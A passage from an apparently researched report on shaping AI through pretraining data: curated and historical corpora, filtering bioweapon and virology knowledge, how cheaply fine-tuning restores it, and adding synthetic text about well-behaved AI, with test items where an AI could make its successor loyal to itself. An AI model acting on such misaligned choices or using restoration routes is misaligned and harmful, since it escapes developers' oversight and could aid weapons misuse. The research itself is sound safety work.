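TypewriterLM has almost five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but did no better on any of the tests, and talkie, with eight times as many, did slightly better. These results exaggerate the capability a model would lose by training on a modern curated library, because the old corpora contain scanning errors and the tests use modern language and science. The comparison with Qwen3-4B also doesn't separate the effects of the kind and amount of text, since Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on as many as 36 trillion tokens.

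A model trained on a narrow corpus may not be an expert even on what that corpus covers. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past, which ought to be talkie's best subject. Recent reasoning models scored over 90 percent on its knowledge and fill-in-the-blank tasks, while talkie struggled even with the fill-in-the-blank tasks. Talkie was only modestly good at imitating the style of a given decade, though it wrote better period passages than GPT-4o or the other open-weight models in the test. These results suggest that a model trained on a broad corpus can outperform a specialized model on the latter's own subject. However, the reasoning models are probably much larger and have had far more training, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the corpus.

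Old text is at least more plentiful than these corpora suggest. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. As of September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed talkie among the largest models of its kind.

### What talkie could do in programming

Programming is a harder test than trivia for a model trained on text up to 1930, because that text contains no code and doesn't describe digital computers. Levine and colleagues gave historical and modern models of several sizes the HumanEval problems, with a few random Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem.

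The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case the team describes, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. To write the decoder, talkie copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions, which is plausible, but it is still far from being able to program.

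Leaving out the text that teaches a skill is probably worse than leaving out the same amount of factual text. A user can look up a missing fact, such as who was president in 1960, but a few examples of Python didn't make talkie good at programming.

### Text that anyone may use

Corpora of openly licensed and public-domain text are much larger and more modern, so they show what a model loses when its developer gives up most of the web but keeps a wide range of sources. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected about 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, patents, government documents, old books, Wikipedia and video transcripts.

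Kandpal and colleagues first trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on the Comma dataset, a cleaned and rebalanced version of the Common Pile, beat those trained on three other openly licensed collections on every test. The FineWeb model did best on most tests, but the Comma model beat it on MMLU and ARC, which reward academic knowledge. The Comma model did significantly worse than the FineWeb model on HellaSwag and two other tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier findings that performance on HellaSwag depends on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, which people rarely publish under an open licence.

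The pattern held at a larger scale. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Comma on 1 trillion tokens, counting repeats, and compared it with models of the same size and training length, such as Meta's first Llama. Comma scored higher on more than half of the tests, and much higher on the programming tests, but lower on HellaSwag and on PIQA, which asks about practical physical tasks. A second version, trained on 2 trillion tokens by going through the same mixture about twice and some sources up to 16 times, was still competitive with Llama 2.

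These are strong results for a corpus without most of the web, but the competing models date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than both versions of Comma on most tests. It had 36 times as much training text as one version and 18 times as much as the other, so it is impossible to say how much of its lead comes from better or more varied text.

Common Corpus, from Pleias, is larger and covers many languages. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (*Common Corpus*, 2026) put it at almost exactly 2 trillion tokens, including 407 billion of government, legal and financial text and 283 billion of code. It contains fewer than 2 percent of the pages from FineWeb's top 1,000 websites. On a multilingual grammar test, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on Common Corpus scored 79.7 percent, against 79.9 for Google's Gemma 3 1B. It trailed Gemma by more on choosing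 the right ending for a story, with 52.6 percent against 59.4, and on choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, with 54.1 against 59.3. Guessing would score 50 percent on each of the last two tests.

The two models differ in more than their data, so the gaps are only suggestive. But they match what Kandpal and colleagues found in a controlled comparison, that a model trained on official, scholarly and historical text learns language well but learns little about everyday life. A committee choosing the best texts for a safe corpus would probably make the same mistake. It might leave out gossip, recipes and arguments about football, which pose little danger, while including chemistry papers that may be very dangerous.

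Langlais and colleagues write that 2 trillion tokens is enough only for models of limited size. A million books would provide only a twentieth of that.

The Common Pile suggests a way to approve more text than people can read. Kandpal and colleagues checked the 1,000 largest websites in their openly licensed web collection by hand, and kept only those whose content was all under an open licence. They also hand-picked over 2,000 YouTube channels, which supplied 1.1 million videos. A safety reviewer could approve sources in the same way, with far less effort than approving each document. The check would be weaker, because a trustworthy publisher can still print something dangerous.

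### Leaving out websites that object

Many websites now use a robots.txt file to tell AI companies not to collect their pages. Honouring those requests removes far less text than an open-licence rule does. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed from FineWeb-Edu every page whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut the corpus by 8 percent, with the largest losses in news, science and technology, and medicine. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), a set of open language models, also applied such blocks to older web data, and lost more English text than text in other languages.

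Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens from each version. The model trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8 percent on ten general tests, and the one trained on everything averaged 42.5. The restricted model's small advantage comes entirely from a 5-point lead on WinoGrande, the pronoun test. Without that test, the restricted model is about 0.3 points behind, which suggests that the restriction made no measurable difference.

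The team then also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut about another 4 percent of the tokens. The average score was 42.6 percent. Scores didn't drop even on questions about political claims and changing facts, where news ought to help most.

The losses were in narrower areas. The restricted model was worse at facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and at spotting claims deliberately altered to fool it. It also did worse on medicine, though only in a longer run. Fan and colleagues took a restricted model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the blocked medical sites. Restoring those sites raised accuracy from 61.4 to 63.0 percent on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, and from 44.5 to 46.9 percent on a set of health and science claims. In a run a seventeenth as long, restoring them slightly lowered the first score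 and barely raised the second. The loss of the best medical sources may only affect a model's accuracy after a lot of training.

The restriction reduced capability so little because websites copy one another. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with a *New York Times* article. These documents made up 0.354 percent of the full corpus and 0.267 percent of the restricted one, so removing the newspaper's own site left about three-quarters of the overlap. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

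This redundancy helps preserve a model's capabilities, but it also makes it harder to keep something out of the model, because blocking the obvious sources leaves many copies behind. Talkie has this problem even though it was filtered by date, which is much simpler than filtering for danger. Its makers used a classifier to remove documents with signs of later knowledge, but some modern introductions, footnotes and misdated documents got through, and the finished model learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

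Owners' objections could also remove far more text in future. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that websites' terms of service restrict crawling for 45 percent of C4, a widely used web corpus, although robots.txt files fully block only 5 percent. A loss of 45 percent may not be as harmless as a loss of 8 percent.

### Restoring skills with later training

If a small corpus leaves a model without a skill, its developer could try to teach that skill afterwards. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, in which Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) tested how well a model can do mathematics and programming with almost no pretraining. They fine-tuned separate models for each subject on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, counting repeats. Some started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. Others started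 from random parameters, or from pretraining on 10 billion tokens of ordinary web text.

The table shows the percentage of problems that the 14-billion-parameter models solved on the first attempt.

| Test | No pretraining | 10 billion tokens | 18 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 92.5 |
| Mathematics competitions, average of four | 29.0 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| LiveCodeBench V5, competitive programming | 51.0 | 53.9 | 60.3 |
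| LiveCodeBench V6 | 48.5 | 52.0 | 57.8 |

Training on 10 billion tokens of general text recovered 84 percent of what the model had lost on competition mathematics by having no pretraining, and about a third of what it had lost on the programming tests. A library of a million books would provide ten times that much text. It therefore looks quite feasible to use a small corpus to train a model that is good at mathematics, if the developer has enough worked solutions.

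Hassid and colleagues tested only subjects that need little knowledge of the world, and they used over 2 million worked problems for each. Even with full pretraining, models trained on mathematics did poorly at programming, and vice versa, so a developer would have to predict which skills users will want and gather training material for each one. Such datasets also often come from other language models, which brings back the problem of ability borrowed from those models.

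talkie provides another test. A developer who goes by ricdomolm fine-tuned both twins on 100,000 records of AI agents working on software problems, then had them try to fix 446 real bugs. The modern twin fixed 5.75 percent on average, according to ricdomolm, in *talkie-web-coder*, and the 1930 model fixed 4.48 percent, according to the companion page, *talkie-1930-coder*. That is a surprisingly small gap for a model with no code in its pretraining. But the modern twin's lead depends heavily on one good run of 31 fixes. Its other two runs fixed 23 each, as did the best two of the 1930 model's five. Both models are also so weak that the test may simply be too hard to tell them apart.

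Reinforcement learning looks less promising as a repair. It rewards a model's successful attempts, so the model must already succeed sometimes, which is why Hassid and colleagues say that it requires pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments in chess and mathematics on how much the starting point matters. In mathematics, the researchers took a 1-billion-parameter model at various stages between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuned each version, and gave it reinforcement learning on about 25,000 problems. Versions with a lower pretraining loss performed better in the end, and this correlation grew stronger with more reinforcement learning. Versions with more pretraining also improved faster.

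If this carries over to restricted corpora, reinforcement learning will preserve or even widen a small-corpus model's disadvantage. But the experiment varied the amount of text, not its coverage, so it provides little evidence about a model trained on plenty of text that leaves out one subject.

### Looking up what the model doesn't know

Facts should be easier to restore than skills, because software can search for relevant documents and place them in the prompt. For example, phi-4's weak factual knowledge would matter less if it had a search engine. The benefit depends on how well a model can use a document about a subject its training data barely covered.

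A model needs little background to copy out a fact, and models trained on data with dangerous biology filtered out could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. Applying unfamiliar material is harder, as talkie's failure to learn Python from a few examples shows. PubMedQA falls in between, since it normally supplies a study's summary and a question about what the study found. The restricted model in Fan and colleagues' experiment was only 1.6 points behind on it, which suggests that a model can read medical research reasonably well without training on the leading medical websites. But that model had trained on plenty of other medical text, and one trained on a corpus with none could do much worse.

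Search also can't help when nothing prompts the model to search. A doctor reading about a patient's symptoms may recall a rare disease without looking anything up, but a model trained on no text about the disease has no reason to search for it by name. The tacit knowledge of everyday life that openly licensed corpora lack is especially hard to look up, because few people would think to search for it.

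### The same channel carries both kinds of knowledge

Any method that can restore harmless knowledge to a restricted model can also give it dangerous knowledge. A search engine that can find a paper on vaccines can also find one on making a virus more infectious. Fine-tuning can teach the model chemistry whether the user is a student or someone planning a poisoning.

Even technical help from a modern model can introduce material that a developer meant to exclude. Levine and colleagues avoided the most accurate scanning software because it inserted modern facts into old documents. But they used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers during later training, and an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in numbered lists, like a modern chatbot. Luo and colleagues were stricter: they built their training answers only from words in a historical passage and a short list of common function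 words, and used software to reject any answer that broke this rule. They still had Claude write the first 1,000 questions.

A developer could limit the model's search tool to approved documents, which would help the model recall what is in the curated corpus but wouldn't supply what the corpus lacks. Or the developer could open the tool to the whole web and filter the results for dangerous subjects. The system's safety would then depend on a topic filter, and a developer who trusts the filter that much could have used it on the pretraining data and kept the rest of the web.

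Search has some advantages over pretraining. The developer can record what people look up, give sensitive documents only to verified users, and withdraw a document after finding a problem with it. A document in a prompt also affects only one conversation, while a document in the corpus can affect the model's behaviour everywhere. A small corpus with an open search tool might therefore help a good deal if the developer mainly worries about models imitating bad text, but it would help much less if the main worry is dangerous knowledge.

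All of these controls work only if the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to any documents or fine-tune it on them. The model would still lack the skill to use those documents, but the results in mathematics and programming suggest that enough worked examples can supply much of that skill.

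## Removing one dangerous subject from a large corpus

A topic filter aims to make a model ignorant of one subject (the forget domain) without harming its understanding of everything else (the retain domain). According to the Chinchilla formula, the amount of text the filter removes from a large corpus hardly matters, so the filter could seriously harm the retain domain only by removing text that other subjects depend on.

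Specialised knowledge is a good target for removal because it comes from a small part of the corpus. Relatively few documents give the details of a virology technique, whereas a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere on the web.

### Deep Ignorance

The most detailed public test on language models is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly web pages, and tried to keep out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous knowledge.

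Their filter has two stages:

1. Software searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on threat-related biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the corpus. About 92 percent pass at this point.
2. A classifier examines the remaining documents and decides which to remove. Its training examples included general biology papers, so that it would learn to tell them apart from the threat-related ones.

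A developer can also skip the classifier and delete every document the word search flags. O'Brien and colleagues call this the strong filter. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main corpus and 9.36 percent of those in a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of pretraining. The filtered models went through the remaining text slightly more than once so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

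The table gives scores in percent. Guessing would score 25 on WMDP-Bio and MMLU.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, choices shown | WMDP-Bio, choices hidden | MMLU | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 55.8 | 47.1 |
| Word list only (strong) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 55.9 | 47.3 |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 55.4 | 51.8 |
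| Strong filter on main corpus, both stages on final set | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 55.8 | 54.1 |

When the models couldn't compare the possible answers, filtering lowered their scores to roughly chance. On the four general tests, the strong filter lowered the average from 56.1 to 55.5 percent, while the other two filters raised it. The increases probably mean little, because they come mostly from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the unfiltered model scored 47.1 percent in one evaluation and 51.9 in another. Without LAMBADA, the strong filter lowers the average by 0.8 points and the other two make no real difference.

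The largest loss is 1.7 points on MMLU, with the strong filter. Four of MMLU's 57 subjects are biological, so some of that drop probably comes from the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering did not degrade unrelated abilities, and the scores support that, at least for models this weak. A longer training run might reveal more damage. When Fan and colleagues removed websites that block AI crawlers, the damage to medical knowledge appeared only in a run about three times as long as this one.

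Filtering also took little compute. Building and running the two-stage filter used 2.6 × 10^20 operations, or 0.83 percent of the compute for training the model. About two-thirds of that went into making examples to train the classifier, which a developer needs to do only once. If the compute for running the classifier grew in proportion to the corpus, filtering 33 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^21 operations, or 0.05 percent of DeepSeek's training compute.

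The team chose to remove too much rather than too little. Even the two-stage filter removed an article about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. A large corpus has plenty of other text like that. The filter also removed papers that would be harder to replace, on Crohn's disease, hepatitis B and the rejection of transplanted lungs.

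### Anthropic's weapons filter

Anthropic tested a broader filter, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions about weapons-related knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which Anthropic describes as a 33 percent reduction.

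The result is weak evidence of how well a filter can work, because the unfiltered model had so little dangerous knowledge to remove. It is better evidence of how filtering affects other capabilities. At the chosen setting, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, or harmless chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisier, improving at some settings and worsening at others. When they made the filter too aggressive, the main losses were in chemistry and biology.

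Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy doesn't always predict how well it works as a filter. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of the six methods they compared on artificial test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model. When they added a prompted classifier to check the documents the smaller model flagged, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without a filter. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A developer may therefore have to train a model on the filtered text to find out whether a filter works.

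### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Deleting whole documents about a dangerous subject also removes the harmless text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology, the subject closest to it. In their corpus, FineWeb-Edu, about 77 percent of documents contained at least one medical token. A document classifier flagged 18 percent of the documents, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical.

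The token classifier uses the text on both sides of a word, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of handling the tokens it flags. Masking leaves them in the model's context but does not train the model to predict them. Removal replaces them with a placeholder, so they are also absent from the context.

To measure the effect, they trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated a compute slowdown:

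1. They plotted the unfiltered models' loss on medical text against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales, and joined the points.
2. They measured a filtered model's loss on the same text.
3. They used the plot to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach that loss.
4. They compared this with the compute that the filtered model had actually used.

Slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

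For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token filtering and about 30-fold with document filtering. Under the Chinchilla rule, compute grows with the square of model size, so the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as well as one with 330 million. The smallest unfiltered model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure is apparently an extrapolation, and it is less certain than the finding that token filtering has a large advantage.

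The slowdown also doesn't measure how hard it is to teach the model medicine afterwards, which takes far less compute. But the filtered models did lose ability, scoring close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one token-filtered model gave bullying and social media as causes.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine much faster than the filtered ones. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale on the removed subjects and stayed small on everything else.

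### What happens to biology as the filter tightens

At the standard setting, token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. Rathi and Radford then varied the filter to remove from 3 to 50 percent of all tokens, and trained models with 521 million parameters on what was left. As the filter tightened, the models got worse at predicting both medical and biology papers. For the same loss on medicine, token filtering reduced performance on biology less than document filtering did.

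The strictest filters made models worse at everything. Rathi and Radford expect large models to recover some of the lost performance because they can learn biology from fewer examples, and the results moved in that direction as the models grew. But a filter that removes half the corpus noticeably reduces general capability, and a developer who keeps adding subjects to the list could end up removing nearly that much.

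How much biology the model loses depends heavily on the classifier. When Rathi and Radford randomly reversed even a small share of the classifier's decisions, the filter became much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to remove more text, but the model then loses more biology. Filtering also has to start early, because leaving the first 40 percent of training unfiltered made it about ten times less effective.

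### Filtering viruses out of biological models

Topic filtering is easier to study in protein language models, because databases record which organism each protein comes from. These models learn to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn to predict words. Biologists use them to estimate, for example, whether a mutation will stop a protein from working.

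In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues reported training versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model, with and without viral proteins. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 percent of the entries.

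Removing all viral proteins from the training data hurt performance on viral proteins more as the models grew. Maiwald and colleagues measured how closely each model's predictions about mutations matched laboratory results, using a correlation that would be 1 for a perfect ranking. On viral proteins, this correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. Filtering never changed the loss on non-viral proteins by more than 0.008, and the two largest models became slightly better at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch when it folds.

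The damage was uneven across viruses. In the largest model, the family that includes HIV accounted for about 78 percent of the increase in viral loss among the families with enough test data. It was also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that predictions about mutations had become worse. The unfiltered model was better at this family than at any other, so filtering had more ability to remove. A filter can appear to have little effect because the model would not have been good at the subject anyway. The team trained only one model per setting, so small differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

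Some developers of released biological models have left viruses out of the training data for safety. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a DNA model trained with up to 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens. They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. Evo 2's predictions for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, but it was competitive with leading protein models on human and bacterial proteins. Brixi and colleagues did not train an unfiltered version for comparison, so it's unclear how much ability the exclusion removed.

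The developers of another model, ESM3-open, also left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers found that this made predictions about mutations in viral proteins substantially worse but made little difference for other proteins.

### Who bears the remaining cost

Removing a subject can matter a great deal to a few users even if it barely changes a model's average score. A doctor who treats liver disease might notice that a chatbot was trained without papers on hepatitis B, though most people never would. Vaccine researchers are especially likely to be affected because, as Roland and colleagues point out, the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. General benchmarks contain too few questions about infectious disease to show how much these users lose.

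Virologists have already run into such limits. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces the viral language model LucaVirus, reports that technical and biosafety problems have constrained the use of the ESM and Evo models in virology. *Protein Set Transformer* notes the exclusions from Evo and ESM3-open and presents a model trained on viruses. Its developers judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2 percent of the viruses in the training data infect humans. Specialists can therefore sometimes build the models they need, but people who intend harm have the same option.

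Document filtering can also inconvenience users who have no interest in the removed subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones.

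### Versions for trusted users

A developer could give the public a filtered model and offer verified doctors and researchers a version that has the missing knowledge. Training each version separately is expensive, because five versions with different combinations of subjects would take five pretraining runs.

A developer could use less compute by training the filtered model first and then continuing to train a copy on the removed text. Rathi and Radford think this would be reasonably efficient. But the developer would still have to run the two versions as separate models, which is wasteful if only a few people use one of them.

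Roland and colleagues propose building all the versions into one model. They add a small module to each layer for each restricted subject. The virology module, for example, always learns from virology text, while the shared parameters learn from it only some of the time. The developer can later switch the module off for the public and on for a virologist. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also tries to confine restricted knowledge to a separate part of the model.

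In a test with children's stories, where certain topics stood in for dangerous subjects, the modular model did as well on the unrestricted stories as an ordinary model given 94 percent of the training. The figure for separately filtered models was 96 percent. In a second series of runs, where the restricted topics made up a fifth of the text, the modular model's figure was about 88 percent with either four or 20 restricted topics. This approach therefore also reduces capability, but the loss did not grow noticeably with the number of topics, and only one training run is needed.

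The team also tried real text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the Lisp programming language, using a model with 800 million parameters. The modular model performed nearly as well on general text as one trained normally on everything. This was a fairly easy test, because the four subjects together made up only about 1 percent of the corpus. The cybersecurity text consisted of research papers, and the model still trained on ordinary code. Removing everything useful for hacking would probably harm its programming ability more.

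O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of restricted documents, which the filtered model can read when it answers their questions. This is the simplest option and needs no extra training. Like any search tool, it should restore facts better than skills.

All these arrangements require the developer to check who its users are and protect the restricted material from theft. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control who uses it, so it can safely publish only the filtered version. A hospital or laboratory that has to run models on its own computers might therefore not get the full version.

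### How easily the knowledge comes back

Filtering is much harder to undo than safety training, but someone with the model's parameters and suitable text can still undo it cheaply. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood over ten times as much further training on threat-related biology as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring the lost knowledge would cost less than $100 in computing, and for their own largest protein model it cost under $80.

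These estimates leave out the work of finding and preparing the data. That matters little for proteins, because most of the relevant data is public, but it may matter more for language models. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Someone with the expertise to assemble it may also need the model's help less.

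In the protein study, larger models needed more training to restore the knowledge, so a much larger model might be better protected. Two groups have measured this training as a fraction of pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that the fraction fell as models grew, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

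Filtered models can also use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with Claude's help and gave the models a paper's abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding a safeguard after pretraining made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no defence withstood every attack the team tried. The ability to use supplied information may not add much risk when the information is easy to find, because a person could read it without the model. The risk is greater if the model can explain or combine documents that the person would not understand.

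A capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from text that passed the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved question, along with whether larger models need more extensive filtering. In an early example, GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in the English documents OpenAI trained it on.

Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could eventually become less effective as models grow, if larger models learn more from the few examples that the filter misses. In experiments so far, filtering has become more effective as models grow. But DeepSeek's V4-Pro has over 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in *Deep Ignorance*, and 320 times as many as the largest one that Roland and colleagues trained.

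## Curating text to shape behaviour

Deceit, cruelty and resistance to being switched off are harder to filter out than specialised knowledge, because a model can learn about them from novels, forums and news reports. Deleting every example would mean discarding a great deal of text, which is one argument for building a corpus only from approved documents. Alternatively, the developer can keep the large corpus and add text that shows the desired behaviour.

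### Rewriting unsafe text instead of deleting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on several versions of a corpus of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Two classifiers rated each document from 0 (safe) to 5, and the team used the higher rating so as to miss as little harmful text as possible. They then changed the corpus in steps:

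1. They kept only the documents rated 0.
2. They added rewritten versions of documents rated 1 to 3, which explained why the subject was sensitive. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
3. They turned documents rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant refuses and gives a reason.
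4. They turned those dialogues into articles about the ethics of each case, which they call moral education.

Every model then received the same training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, almost no harmful requests succeeded with any model. Differences appeared after the team fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics, which made them less likely to refuse. The table gives results in percent, and its first column shows how often harmful requests succeeded after that fine-tuning.

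| Pretraining text | Attack success | Average of nine benchmarks | GSM8K, mathematics | TriviaQA, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8 | 42.8 | 7.0 | 35.2 |
| Documents rated 0 only | 43.8 | 42.7 | 5.7 | 34.6 |
| With rewritten documents | 33.6 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 33.0 |
| With refusals and moral education too | 20.0 | 42.9 | 4.7 | 33.3 |

Deleting the unsafe text made the model slightly easier to attack. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. The difference was five points between two small models, which is better evidence that deletion failed to help than that it did harm. Adding text had a larger effect. Refusals lowered attack success from 33.6 to 25.1 percent, and moral education lowered it to 20.0 percent.

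Neither deleting nor adding text changed the benchmark average much, though the final model was about 2 points worse than the original at both mathematics and general knowledge. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe text could leave a model without many facts, but their model trained that way lost almost nothing. Most documents were rated 0, so the safe subset was still a large corpus. The models were also too weak for the benchmarks to show much. They scored 27 to 29 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent.

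The best result came from scattering a warning tag through unsafe passages during pretraining, so that the model learned to associate the tag with harm. When the model later writes an answer, software checks how likely the tag is to follow each candidate continuation and drops the half where it is most likely. This brought attack success down to 8.4 percent. The method resembles Dearnaley's proposal to mark good and bad behaviour in the training text, but doesn't require rewriting the whole corpus. Introducing the tags only after pretraining left attack success at about 30 percent. The software check is easy to remove, so it gives little protection once someone has downloaded an open-weight model.

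Rewriting text is cheap compared with pretraining. Maini and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to produce about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. At the rate Niklaus and colleagues achieved with smaller generators, that would take about 3,000 GPU-hours, or $9,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. Using the larger Llama model would probably cost several times more.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* more directly compares removing text with adding it. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and changed only the text about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI and stories about malevolent machines, which removed about 9 percent of the corpus. For two others, they left the corpus unfiltered and added synthetic documents amounting to about 1 percent of it. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's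 described them behaving well when the stakes were high.

The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI assistant two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to either the developers' goals or the assistant's own. The first group of questions came from articles about AI safety, and the second came from textbooks. The researchers wrote synthetic documents only about situations like those in the first group. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any later training.

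| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1 percent good text did far more to shape behaviour than filtering out 9 percent of the corpus. Doing both worked about as well as adding the good text alone.

One possible reason is that many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. The filtered model's training data had hardly any examples of an AI behaving well or badly in a difficult situation. The documents may also have resembled the test, which would make the result less impressive. The researchers generated about 2,800 good documents for each article question. The results on the textbook questions show that the model learned more than a set of answers, but those questions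 have the same format as the article questions and concern the same kinds of risk.

The unfiltered model's score is also hard to interpret. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so a score of 45 may reflect little preference either way more than a learned tendency to misbehave. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools, which these models were too weak to attempt.

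The advantage persisted after later training. The researchers trained all the models on the same 2.15 million example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model then chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, and the model with good examples did so 9 percent of the time. Only a small part of the later training concerned safety, and the safety examples mostly dealt with toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking. Training directly against those two behaviours might narrow the gap.

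Adding the good documents only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit. Even with half a billion tokens of them added only in the final 1 percent, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when the documents were included throughout. A developer can therefore try this on an existing model and revise the documents if they don't work, whereas each revision of a curated corpus requires a new pretraining run.

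The additions did reduce capability, as these scores after later training show:

| Pretraining text | Average of seven tests | MMLU | ARC-Easy | PIQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 49% | 53% | 85% | 66% | 35% |
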